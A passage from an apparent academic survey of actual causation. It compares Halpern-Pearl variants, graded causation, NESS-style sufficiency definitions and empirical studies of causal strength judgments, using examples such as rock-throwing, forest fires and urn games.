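The strength of C is the share of rounds in which the check succeeds. Over many rounds it approaches:

- strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

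The two tests differ by design in how they handle background conditions, because people seem content if a cause was necessary in the actual conditions, but they want it to be sufficient in slightly different conditions too.

Let A be the other event, and suppose that both C and A occurred. If E needs both, C was necessary, since A is held fixed, and C is sufficient whenever A happens. The strength of C is then (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A), which simplifies to 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)). If either event is enough, C was not necessary, because A would have produced E anyway, but C is always sufficient, so its strength is P(C).

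If two independent events have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and E requires both, the rare event has strength 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and the common one has strength 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If either event is enough for E, the order reverses, and the rare event has strength 0.1 and the common one 0.9.

Icard and colleagues assume that P reflects a single sense of what is normal, which combines rules and frequencies, so a forbidden act has a low P even if people do it often. They did not test whether people sample imagined situations, and note that the formula could still hold without that assumption if P simply stood for normality.

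### Correlation across imagined situations

Tadeg Quillien proposed a different measure in 2020. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the version he developed with Lucas. In this version, people again imagine many situations, but the strength of a cause is an effect size, like the one a scientist would report after an experiment. In simple cases it equals the correlation between cause and effect across the imagined situations, which is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

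For two independent events, the correlation works out as follows:

- if E needs both, the strength of C is √[P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))];
- if either is enough, it is √[P(C)(1 − P(A)) / (P(C) + P(A) − P(C)P(A))].

With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the results resemble those of Icard and colleagues:

| Rule | Event | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | rare (0.1) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
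| Both needed | common (0.9) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Either is enough | rare (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either is enough | common (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Intuitively, when both events are needed and the common one nearly always happens, whether the effect occurs usually depends on the rare one. When either event is enough, the common one usually causes the effect, so the rare one seldom makes a difference.

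When either C or another event is enough to produce the effect, the measures disagree about how the other event's probability affects the strength of C. It makes no difference on the formula from Icard and colleagues, whereas on the correlation measure C becomes weaker as the other event becomes more common.

### When breaking a rule makes someone less of a cause

Earlier experiments had shown that people rate a rule-breaker as more of a cause when both acts are needed. Nobody had predicted that they would rate the rule-breaker as less of a cause when either act is enough, so Icard and colleagues tested this. They reused the story of Suzy, Billy and the motion detector from the research on superseding and wrote new ones, in which characters ignore a signal, violate company policy or steal from a friend. Suzy always behaves properly, but Billy breaks a rule in some versions. Participants rated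 from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome, whereas Kominsky and colleagues had asked about Suzy.

A second experiment replaced the rules with frequencies. In one story, Professor Smith gets new computers if two committees both approve or, in another version, if either does. The budget committee approves applications either almost always or almost never. Each experiment recruited 480 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question, including 110 people in the second.

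| What made the event abnormal | Rule | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule (426 people) | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Breaking a rule (426 people) | either is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Being rare (370 people) | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Being rare (370 people) | either is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal occurred in both experiments, though it was smaller than the familiar effect, especially for rules. It is hard to explain if blame, accountability or responsibility drives these ratings, since the person who behaved worse received the lower rating. Icard and colleagues leave open that blame plays some part. When both acts were needed, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating least in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest this is because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

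Stories about people might invite social reasoning, so Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, showed participants animations of physical interactions instead. They found the same patterns, including cases in which people preferred the normal event as the cause.

### A hundred versions of one bet

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) replaced "almost always" and "almost never" with exact probabilities. Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one experiment he needs green from the left box and blue from the right to win a dollar, and in the other either one is enough. He always draws both. The researchers varied the chance of each colour from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives a hundred versions, and asked people how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win.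 In the first experiment 999 people gave 4,964 ratings, and in the second 1,013 people gave 5,039.

The ratings confirmed the reversal. People rated the green ball as more of a cause the rarer it was when Joe needed both colours, and as less of a cause the rarer it was when either was enough. Morris and colleagues then compared each formula with the average ratings across the hundred versions. Icard and colleagues' formula correlated with the ratings at 0.73 when Joe needed both colours and 0.64 when either was enough. It matched the ratings clearly better than every other formula in the second experiment. In the first, an older measure did equally well, which was the amount by which learning of the cause raises the probability of the effect.

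No formula in the comparison fitted the ratings when a draw was certain. When Joe needed both and the left box held only green balls, the average rating for green, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.27, whereas the trend in the other versions implied a rating between 0.41 and 0.44. When blue was certain, the rating for green was 0.70, well above the predicted 0.53 to 0.55. When green was certain, the chance of blue had no effect on green's rating. Under the formula from Icard and colleagues, the strength of a certain event equals the probability of the other event, so the chance of blue should have mattered most in this case.

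Correlation does better on this point. If Joe needs both colours and blue is not certain, the strength of green falls to 0 as green becomes certain, however likely blue is. Correlation also accounts for another surprising result, which earlier studies had not found. When either colour was enough, people rated green lower the more common blue was. The effect was small and came mostly from versions in which blue was certain. In those versions the correlation measure gives green a strength of 0, because Joe would have won in any case. People's average rating was 0.64, so the measure predicts the direction of the effect but gives a strength far below people's ratings.

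### Three urns

Quillien and Lucas devised a game in which the two measures differ more. A player draws a ball from each of several urns and wins if enough of them are coloured. Konuk and colleagues used three urns, with chances of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 of drawing a coloured ball, and a player needed at least two coloured balls to win. Participants played ten rounds, then watched another player draw three coloured balls. They rated from 1 to 9 whether that player won because of each ball and each pair of balls. The analysis included 356 of the 400 people recruited.

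For single balls, the intermediate urn received the highest ratings, and the low and high urns did not differ significantly. Quillien and Lucas had found the same. The simplest form of the correlation measure, which uses only the odds of each urn, gives 0.91 for the intermediate urn and 0.22 for each of the others. The formula from Icard and colleagues gives about 0.05 for the low urn, 0.48 for the intermediate one and 0.50 for the high one, because removing any one ball still leaves a winning pair, so only sufficiency counts. Quillien and Lucas's full model adds a tendency for imagined situations to stay close to the actual one. It gives the low urn a slightly higher score than the high one, a difference the ratings did not show.

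The pairs were the new part of the study. People rated "intermediate and high" highest. If they had added or averaged their ratings for each member of a pair, "low and intermediate" should have done just as well, since the low and high urns had similar ratings. People seem to assess the pair as a unit, and both measures predict the top rating for "intermediate and high" if one treats "both balls are coloured" as a single event. Across all the questions the correlation measure fitted the ratings better, although the formula from Icard and colleagues was better on the pairs alone.

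A second experiment used rules in which either of two pairs was enough to win. Neither measure fully explained the results, especially for losses. Konuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that people sometimes imagine several variables changing together.

### One witness for two causes

These results are a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's graded definition. It does agree with people when an effect needs two events, since both rank the rarer event as the better cause.

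When either event is enough to produce the outcome, as with the lightning and the match, the original and updated definitions give both events the same witness, the world with no lightning, no match and no fire. Because the grade depends on how normal the witness is, both events get the same grade under every normality ordering.

The two boxes in Joe's game play interchangeable roles, but when one colour is common and the other rare, people rate the common one as more of a cause. Ratings also differ in the urn example. Under the updated definition, the balls from the low and intermediate urns should tie because they share their best witness, the world where both are missing and only the high urn yields a coloured ball. People rated the intermediate ball clearly higher.

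Morris and colleagues, who also point out the shared witness, tested two versions of the graded definition on the game where either colour is enough. In one, the world with neither ball is at least as normal as the actual world only if each colour is no more likely than not. The other uses the total probability of the two worlds. The definition's fit to the ratings suffers in both, but they stress that they were testing their own numerical adaptation of a theory that only ranks. The poor fit therefore doesn't count against the theory itself, but the tie remains because it is a matter of rank.

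*Graded Causation and Defaults* appeared before these experiments. Its defenders' most natural reply is to change the normality ordering, since the framework leaves the choice of norms open. *Following the FAD* proposes a repair for both Hitchcock's theory and the graded definition, based on the view that ordinary causal claims express responsibility. Changing the ordering may help in other cases, but it cannot by itself rank one cause above another when both have the same witness.

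Changing the underlying definition does not help. Testing the match under Hall's theory means switching off the lightning, which leads to the same witness. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are parts of one joint cause and share a single witness.

A richer model does separate them. With the variables "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the modified definition makes each event a full cause with its own witness, in which the other event still occurs. If lightning is rare, dropped matches are common and the two witnesses break the equations in equally unusual ways, the lightning has the more normal witness and so ranks as the better cause, which is the opposite of what people say.

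The urns raise a further problem for the modified definition. It counts pairs of balls as the causes, because the player still wins if only one is missing. The witness for "intermediate and high" is a world with a coloured ball from the low urn and none from the others. That world is less normal than the actual one, since a coloured ball from the high urn is expected. The normality clause therefore excludes this pair as a cause, even though people rated it highest.

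Someone could accept all this and keep the graded definition for events that were each necessary. Icard and colleagues leave open whether a theory related to Halpern and Hitchcock's could explain the reversal. Such a theory would probably need something like Icard and colleagues' test of sufficiency, because removing both events in these cases does not distinguish the common one from the rare one.

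### The antidote and Billy's throw again

Causal strength can also distinguish some cases that have the same equations, such as the forest fire and the unneeded antidote. Suppose that lightning, a dropped match and poisoning each have probability 0.01, and that the bodyguard adds an antidote one time in ten. The correlation measure gives the lightning and the match 0.71 each, but it gives the absence of poison 0.95 and the antidote only 0.03. The formula from Icard and colleagues does not help here, because it gives the antidote a higher score (0.1) than the match (0.01).

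The antidote's strength still depends on how rare poisoning is. At a court where half of all drinks contain poison, it rises to 0.30, even though this cup contains none. Halpern and Hitchcock's clause had the same weakness.

Preemption is a more serious problem. The bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws, so if they are equally likely to throw, their throws correlate equally with the shattering. The correlation measure therefore gives both throws the same strength, although Billy's rock never touched the bottle. On the formula from Icard and colleagues, Billy's throw is always sufficient, so its strength is at least the probability that he throws. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a fuller account of which variables to hold fixed when testing necessity to handle preemption, but no choice of those variables would lower the contribution from sufficiency.

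Responsibility avoids this mistake because the HP definition is applied first to determine whether Billy's throw was a cause. A strength measure could do the same if it were applied only to events that already count as causes under some definition of actual causation. With the updated definition, Billy's throw would be excluded, and the antidote would remain a very weak cause of the victim's survival.

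## Definitions built on causal sufficiency

The strength formula from Icard and colleagues assigns some causal strength to Billy's throw, because the bottle is sure to break whenever he throws. Some philosophers and lawyers similarly define causation by what guarantees an effect, instead of by what would have happened without the cause. Their definitions require a stricter kind of guarantee, which Billy's throw does not provide.

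### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In his example, a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit was insufficient by itself because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The three conditions together were sufficient, and the short circuit was a necessary part of them because the other two would not have been enough without it. The combination was unnecessary because the house could have burned down in other ways.

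From 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a close relative, the NESS test. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Both ideas go back to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959). The test handles the fire with two sufficient sources without requiring us to imagine that either was absent. The dropped match, the dry wood and the oxygen were together enough for a fire, but the wood and oxygen alone were not. The match is therefore a cause whether or not lightning also struck, and the same reasoning makes the lightning a cause.

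The rock-throwing case looks like a counterexample. Billy's throw guarantees that the bottle ends up broken, because either his rock breaks it or Suzy's already has. Removing his throw from the set removes that guarantee, so his throw seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set that contains only that throw.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains Wright's answer, which is to distinguish two kinds of sufficiency. Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. Wright calls the poisoning lawfully sufficient for Victoria's death, because we can deduce from it that she will soon be dead. Causal sufficiency requires a sequence of causal laws that leads to the effect, with every condition of each law actually met. The poisoning fails this requirement because poison kills by taking effect on a living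 person, and Victoria died before it could. Likewise, a thrown rock breaks a bottle by hitting it, and Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

Pearl shared the intuition behind the NESS test but thought the language of logical necessity and sufficiency could not express it, so he proposed structural equations instead. Wright distrusted them because he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation". Beckers thinks the two approaches are closer than Wright supposes. A structural equation, like one of Wright's causal laws, specifies what follows from a full set of conditions, and it holds in only one direction. The equation FF = max(L, MD) combines two laws, one for lightning and one for matches.

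### Six kinds of sufficiency

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers complains that Pearl stated the NESS intuition but never returned to it. Halpern describes clause AC2(b) of the original and updated HP definitions as a sufficiency condition. A sufficient set in the NESS sense contains only events that happened, whereas AC2(b) checks whether the effect follows from the candidate cause together with a contingency that may not have happened. In the prisoner case, A's loading the gun passed the original test because the contingency included a shot that B never fired. The updated version adds more checks but still does not require the contingency to be actual. A defender could say that these checks indirectly ensure that some other set, made up of actual events, is sufficient. Beckers can't rule this out in general, but points out that Halpern and Pearl never tried to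 show it.

He therefore starts again, with three ways in which X = x can guarantee Y = y:

- **Direct sufficiency.** Y = y holds in every context when X is set to x, whatever values all the other endogenous variables take.
- **Strong sufficiency.** There is a set N of variables, including Y, such that X = x is directly sufficient for all the values in N together.
- **Weak sufficiency.** Y = y holds in every context when X is set to x and nothing else is touched.

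Each has an "actual" counterpart, which requires the guarantee only in the actual context. That makes six.

Suppose a button sends a signal and the signal sounds an alarm, so S = B and A = S. Pressing the button is not directly sufficient for the alarm, because someone could block the signal. But it is directly sufficient for the signal, which is directly sufficient for the alarm. Beckers proves that such a chain of direct sufficiency amounts to strong sufficiency, and calls the set N the network through which the cause guarantees the effect. Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency.

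Billy's throw shows the difference between strong and weak sufficiency. In the five-variable model, BT = 1 is weakly sufficient for BS = 1 because the bottle breaks in every context in which he throws. It is not strongly sufficient, because his throw guarantees that his rock or Suzy's will hit but not which one, so no fixed chain of events leads from his throw to the shattering.

### Twelve definitions

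Sufficiency is half of the NESS idea. The other half, necessity, has two readings:

- **Contrastive necessity.** X has some other value x′ with which the set would no longer be sufficient.
- **Minimal necessity.** The set is no longer sufficient once X = x is removed from it.

Six kinds of sufficiency and two of necessity give twelve definitions. Each replaces AC2 and keeps AC1 and AC3, and in each the rest of the sufficient set must consist of actual events. Many of the twelve coincide:

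| Sufficiency | Contrastive necessity | Minimal necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, in the actual context | the modified HP definition | nothing can satisfy it |
| Weak, in every context | counts Billy's throw as a cause | rejects some but-for causes |
| Strong, in either sense | the definition Beckers recommends | counts anything that is strongly sufficient by itself |
| Direct, in either sense | finds only causes that appear in the effect's own equation | the same definition |

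The definition in the first cell reduces to AC2 of the modified HP definition. Setting X and some other variables W to their actual values changes nothing in the model, so the effect still occurs and the sufficiency clause holds automatically. This leaves only the necessity clause, which requires that for some x′, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values removes the effect. The proof covers effects of the form Y = y, not arbitrary combinations of events. Neither of the older HP definitions matches any of the twelve.

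Beckers concludes that the modified definition, unlike its predecessors, captures the NESS intuition. This supports the definition less than it seems to, because in the actual context every set of actual events, even the empty set, is weakly sufficient for whatever happened. The sufficiency clause therefore excludes nothing, and the definition relies on a but-for test with some variables held fixed. The cell beside the modified definition is likewise empty because minimal necessity would require the effect not to occur even though nothing had changed.

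Direct and strong sufficiency each hold in the actual context exactly when they hold in every context. This is because the context in these models affects only the variables at the start of each chain, and both kinds of sufficiency already require the effect to follow whatever values the variables outside the set and its network take.

The idea can also be used to compute causes. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the actual causes of an event under the modified definition. It starts from the absence of the effect and works backwards through the equations, at each step keeping the combinations of values that are directly sufficient for what comes next. Earlier exact methods either returned a single smallest cause or did not guarantee finding every cause. The computation still grows exponentially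 in the worst case, but the experiments show that the method is practical for models of up to 15 variables.

Beckers rejects the other definitions. Direct sufficiency wrongly excludes pressing the button as a cause of the alarm. Weak sufficiency in every context with minimal necessity fails if the alarm needs both the button and the signal, A = B ∧ S, and the button still sends the signal. The alarm depends on the signal, but the definition doesn't count the signal as a cause, because pressing the button guarantees the alarm, which makes the signal redundant in every sufficient set. Strong sufficiency with minimal necessity fails on Hall's railway story. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is strongly sufficient for the arrival and so counts as a cause, although not flipping it would also have been sufficient.

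### The network definition

That leaves strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. X = x is a cause of Y = y if both occur, X is minimal, and there are a set W of other variables and a network N containing Y such that:

- X = x, together with the actual values of W, is sufficient for Y = y along N;
- for some other value x′, X = x′ together with the same values of W is not sufficient for Y = y along N or along any smaller network inside it.

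The second clause covers smaller networks because, if an alternative value produced the effect through part of the same route, the actual value would not have been needed.

For Suzy's throw, W can be empty:

1. ST = 1 guarantees SH = 1, which guarantees BS = 1 whatever Billy's rock does. Her throw is sufficient along the network {SH, BS}.
2. ST = 0 guarantees SH = 0, but then the bottle breaks only if BH = 1, and BH lies outside the network. Not throwing is therefore not sufficient along {SH, BS} or along {BS}.

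Her throw is a cause. The backup makes no difference, because it works by a different route.

Billy's throw is not strongly sufficient by itself for the bottle to break, so W must include other actual events. If W contains Suzy's throw or her hit, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws. If W contains BH = 0, his throw cannot hit the bottle. His throw is therefore not a necessary part of any sufficient set of actual events.

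Suppose lightning and a match both occur, and either is enough to start a fire. Lightning is directly sufficient for the fire, but the absence of lightning is not, since there might be no match either. So the network definition counts lightning as a cause by itself, and likewise the match. The older Halpern-Pearl definitions agree, while the modified one makes lightning and the match two parts of one joint cause. The network definition never sets the match to a value it did not have as part of the sufficient set.

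The older versions do worse on trumping, where one potential cause overrides another without interrupting any process. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. The corporal obeys the major, and obeys the sergeant only if the major is silent. Most people say that only the major's order caused the charge. The original and updated definitions also count the sergeant's order as a cause, because the charge depends on it in the contingency where the major says nothing. On the network definition, the sergeant's order is not sufficient by itself, because the major might have shouted "Halt!" Adding the major's actual order makes the set sufficient, but the sergeant's order is then unnecessary. The network definition therefore counts only the major's order as a cause, as does the modified definition.

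### Halpern and Pearl's examples and six variations

To avoid relying on his own intuitions, Beckers tests the network definition on Halpern and Pearl's examples and mostly uses their verdicts. He finds that it agrees with the updated version on every example in their 2005 paper except trumping. Where the updated and modified versions disagree on the later counterexamples, it agrees with the modified version. In Weslake's lamp, for instance, switch A is not a cause, because the only set that guarantees the light without relying on a non-actual position is the matching pair B and C.

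Beckers reports one case where the network definition disagrees with the modified version. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay, and the first two, who vote to go, get their way against the other three. Under the modified version, the first vote is a cause by itself, and each of the others is part of a joint cause. If the second voter and one opponent of the round-up had both switched, there would have been a 3–2 majority for staying. So if parts of causes count as causes, even the votes against the round-up caused it. He says the network definition counts only the first two votes as causes, which matches Halpern's intuition.

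That is a mistake. The first vote, for the round-up, and the three votes against it together guarantee the round-up. If the second voter agrees with the first, their shared choice wins, and if not, the last four agree against the first, who then decides under the rules. If one of the three opposing votes were changed, the set would no longer guarantee the round-up, because if the second voter then opposed it, the majority rule would apply and everyone would stay, 3–2. Each opposing vote is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual votes. The network definition thus counts all five votes as causes, as the older HP versions do, so the ranch example gives no reason to prefer it over them.

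The modified and network definitions disagree about an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders a follower to join in shooting a victim, and both shoot at once. Either shot would kill, and the follower always does what the leader does, so Y = X ∨ D and X = D, where D is the leader's action, X is the follower's and Y is the death. Under the modified definition, the leader's action is a but-for cause, since without it nobody shoots, and the follower's shot is not part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict morally intolerable. Under the network definition, the follower's shot is also a cause, because it is directly sufficient for the death and holding fire is not.

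The second test checks for consistency across six cases. All six use the prisoner's equation, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and in all of them A loads B's gun and C shoots. The cases differ in whether B shoots and whether B's and C's actions are linked. The question in each case is whether A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, counting parts of causes as causes.

| Does B shoot? | Link between B and C | Original | Updated | Modified | Network |
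|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | B shoots because C does | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | C shoots because B does | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | none | yes | no | no | no |
| no | B shoots only if C does not | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | C shoots only if B does not | yes | yes | yes | no |

On the network definition, loading the gun is a cause exactly when B fires it. Loading is not sufficient without B's shot, and once C's shot is in the set, loading is unnecessary. The original version is also consistent, but only because it counts loading as a cause in every case. Under the other two, whether loading counts depends on the link between B and C. In the last row, the modified version makes A part of a cause because the prisoner would have lived if B had shot and A had not loaded the gun. Beckers allows that these changes might have a rationale. One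 could argue that when B shoots only because C does, C's act controls everything. But that argument would also excuse the gang member, and nobody has explained the last row.

### Objections to the network definition

Every event that the modified definition counts as a cause is also a cause on the network definition, so the new definition inherits some familiar problems. In Hall's railway story, with one variable for each track, the flip is still a cause of the train's arrival. The antidote in the story of the two bodyguards is still a cause too. The unneeded antidote in the coffee is also a cause, because its equation matches the fire's. Changing the kind of sufficiency doesn't solve the problem of isomorphism, and anyone who adopts the definition still needs better models or defaults for these cases.

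The definition can also count an event as a cause even if the effect does not depend on it under any intervention. Beckers gives an abstract example that fits the railway. A single variable records which track the train takes. Flipping the switch sends the train to the right. Otherwise it goes left, where a second switch sends it down one of two branches. All the tracks lead to the station. Flipping the switch guarantees the right-hand track and hence the arrival. Not flipping it does not guarantee either left-hand branch, so not flipping is not sufficient for the arrival along the same network, and the flip counts as a cause. If the left-hand line had no fork, the flip would not be a cause. Beckers finds both answers plausible, but it is hard to see why a fork in a track the train never took should matter.

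Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, raises a similar problem about unused options. One dose of a poison kills. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and he dies. Under both the NESS test and the modified definition, Jane is not a cause if Julie could have given any amount, but she is a cause if Julie's only alternative was half a dose. The network definition gives the same results, because Jane's half guarantees the death if Julie must give at least another half. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done, and prefers to count any contribution as a cause, even 1% of a dose.

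A defender of the NESS test can truthfully describe Julie as giving at least half a dose. That was enough together with Jane's half, but would not have been enough without Jane's half. In a model, this means using one variable for each half of Julie's dose, and Jane is then a cause whatever Julie's options were. But the modeler must decide how finely to divide the dose. If the variables stand for hundredths, a 1% contribution also counts as a cause, as Dyrkolbotn wants.

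### Sufficiency in Halpern and Pearl's own work

Halpern and Pearl came close to a sufficiency condition in 2005 with a variant that they called strong causation. It adds a clause, AC2(c), to the updated definition, requiring the effect to occur when X = x under every setting of the variables in W, not just the setting used as the contingency. This condition is between weak and strong sufficiency. Under it, the sergeant's order is not a cause, because the order would fail if the major shouted "Halt!" Halpern and Pearl thought the variant too strong, partly because of this verdict. Beckers replies that most people share the verdict and that Halpern's own modified definition now implies it.

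In 2008 Halpern also proposed a definition modelled on the NESS test. He thought the test's main weakness was that it lacked a clear account of what makes a set sufficient, and he supplied one using ideas from the HP definition. His definition agrees with the HP definition on all of Halpern and Pearl's 2005 examples, and its causes are always single events. Beckers argues that it does not capture Wright's test because it misses some but-for causes. Suppose a trainee assassin fails to shoot and the supervisor shoots the victim instead. The death depends on the supervisor's shot, but Halpern's definition does not count the shot as a cause. This is partly a criticism of how Halpern interpreted Wright, who clarified the test only in 2011, but any definition of causation should count the fatal shot as a cause.

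Halpern's 2016 book also defines sufficient causality. A sufficient cause must guarantee the effect in every context, be minimal, and include at least one event that is part of an actual cause. When either the lightning or the match is enough for the forest fire, each is a sufficient cause. When the fire needs both, only the pair is a sufficient cause. The modified definition instead counts the pair as the cause when either is enough, and each event as a cause when both are needed. Billy's throw guarantees the shattering in every context, but it is not a sufficient cause because it is not part of an actual cause. The requirement to include part of an actual cause has the same role as intermediate events in Wright's account. Because of this requirement, sufficient causality presupposes a definition of actual causation and can't replace one.

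### Chains of actual events

Beckers's formal version of Wright's test takes intermediate events into account. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if, by the equation for E, C = c and some other actual events are together sufficient for E = e, but those other events alone are not. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes, all of them actual, leads from C = c to E = e. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of the bottle's breaking because it makes her rock hit the bottle, and the hit breaks it. Billy's throw is not, because the chain would have to include his rock hitting the bottle, which didn't happen.

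This test also counts too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy does. Her not throwing is a NESS cause of her rock not hitting the bottle, which is a NESS cause of Billy's rock hitting it, and Billy's hit shatters the bottle. The test therefore counts Suzy's inaction as a cause of the shattering.

Beckers and Vennekens avoid this with a 2017 definition that, as Beckers later realized, adds a counterfactual condition to the NESS test. C = c must be a NESS cause of E = e, and there must be some other value c′ such that C = c′ would not have been one. Suzy's inaction no longer counts as a cause, since her throwing would also have been a NESS cause of the shattering. But her throw in the original story doesn't count either, because her not throwing would also have been a NESS cause. The definition therefore implies that nobody's throw broke the bottle. Beckers and Vennekens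 appealed to probability to defend this kind of verdict in some preemption cases, and in 2018 they added timing.

The counterfactual NESS definition is a simpler remedy. C = c is a cause if it is a NESS cause along some path, and some alternative value of C would not be a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. Suzy's throw is a cause because it works through her rock's hitting, while her not throwing would also have worked through Billy's rock, which is not on that path. Her inaction in the other story is not a cause, because its path includes her rock's failing to hit, and throwing would have broken the bottle along part of that path. This comparison of paths resembles the network definition. Beckers describes the counterfactual NESS definition as in many ways a simplification of the network one, though he leaves the exact relation open.

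All these definitions assume that a variable's causes fix its value. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops this assumption, and Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses the resulting models for a new definition. On this definition, an event is a cause if the effect depends on it in some structural simplification of the model. He derives the definition from the purpose of causal claims rather than from test cases, and takes that purpose to be communicating and learning causal models efficiently. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects that it remains unclear how such models can represent actions and change over time, and works instead in the situation calculus, a logic designed for reasoning about actions.

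### Starting from an open question

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, ask whether a cause produces its effect when the outcome is still open. They start with the equations and a list of what actually happened, then delete items from the list until the rest no longer settles whether the effect occurs. An event c is a cause of e if both occurred and:

- in some such reduced model, adding c makes e true, and still does when any of the variables are forced to their actual values;
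- there is no such reduced model in which adding the absence of c makes e true.

In the fire example, they delete all the facts and add the lightning, and the fire follows. In the rock example, they keep only the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. This leaves open whether the bottle breaks, and adding Suzy's throw implies that it does. Billy's throw does not count as a cause, because forcing his rock to miss, as it actually did, cuts the connection between his throw and the bottle breaking.

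This account departs from the HP definitions on the railway example. With a variable for each track, the equations alone guarantee that the train arrives, because it takes one track or the other. No deletion leaves the arrival undetermined, so the flip is not a cause. The antidote in the two bodyguards' drink is not a cause either, since the equations guarantee that the victim lives.

The table compares the verdicts, using the five-variable model of the rocks and one variable for each railway track.

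| Candidate cause | Modified HP | Network | Counterfactual NESS | Beckers and Vennekens (2017) | Open outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, with the match also sufficient | part of a cause | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flipping the railway switch | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Antidote, with poison added because of it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
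| Antidote with no poison | part of a cause | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The obedient gang member's shot | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On these cases, Andreas and Günther's account gives the wrong result only for the unneeded antidote, which they admit they can't separate from the fire. They suspect that a proper distinction between events and absences would help.

Its success with the railway is less secure than the table suggests. The simple model of an assassin with a backup, B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B), has the same structure as the railway. In this model the victim dies whether or not the assassin acts, so the assassin does not count as a cause until one adds a variable for the backup's readiness. Hitchcock objected that real switches have such conditions too, since a train can use a track only if the track is clear. Andreas and Günther reply that each track then needs a variable for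 its condition, and that the last clause of their definition excludes the flip as a cause in the resulting model. But the assassin's poison may also work only if it is fresh. If the model has variables for both the poison's freshness and the backup's readiness, its equations match those of the two-track railway, and the clause excludes the assassin as a cause as well.

*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) criticizes seven definitions that Andreas and Günther published between 2020 and 2025. The later ones let one delete an unrelated event from the list only if it is deviant, for instance because it breaks a moral norm. Suppose a supervisor stands ready to shoot if a trainee assassin loses his nerve. The supervisor's readiness is deviant, so one can delete it, and the trainee's shot counts as a cause of the death. Beckers then imagines a trainee surgeon who saves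 a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if she doesn't. The structure is the same, but this supervisor's readiness isn't deviant, so one can't delete it, and the trainee's operation doesn't count as a cause of the patient's survival. Hall's definition had the same problem with the caretaker and the reliable time lock.

Andreas and Günther divide their accounts into three rival types, based on what would have happened without the cause, on whether the cause brings about the effect from an open state, or on whether the cause completes a minimal sufficient set, as in Mackie's and Wright's accounts. Beckers proves that their 2025 definition, which starts from an open state, gives the same verdict in every model as one of their 2024 definitions based on sufficient sets. He also proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to a counterfactual version, which requires that supposing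 the cause absent does not make the effect true, instead of requiring that the reduced model leave the effect open. If the effect followed both from the cause's presence and from its absence, it would follow from the rest of the reduced model alone, so the two requirements are equivalent. He adds that the central clause is again strong sufficiency along the variables whose equations the reduced model keeps.

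Beckers accepts in principle that two definitions can agree on every case and still disagree about what makes something a cause. But Andreas and Günther argue against counterfactual accounts by pointing to the verdicts those accounts give, and that argument can't work against a counterfactual account that gives the same verdicts as their own.

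## Why no definition has been accepted as final

The table shows how five definitions treat six cases. An M marks a verdict that changes under another proposed model of the same story. An O marks a verdict that changes under another normality ordering.

| Candidate cause | Original | Updated | Modified | Graded | Beckers's network definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped match, with lightning also sufficient | yes (M) | yes (M) | part of a cause (M) | yes (M, O) | yes (M) |
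| Suzy's throw, but not Billy's | yes (M) | yes (M) | yes (M) | yes (M, O) | yes (M) |
| Antidote with no poison | yes (M) | yes (M) | part of a cause (M) | no (O) | yes (M) |
| Antidote, with poison added because of it | yes | yes | yes | no (O) | yes |
| Switch A of the lamp | yes (M) | yes (M) | no (M) | yes (M, O) | no (M) |
| Flipping the railway switch | yes (M) | yes (M) | yes (M) | no (O) | yes (M) |

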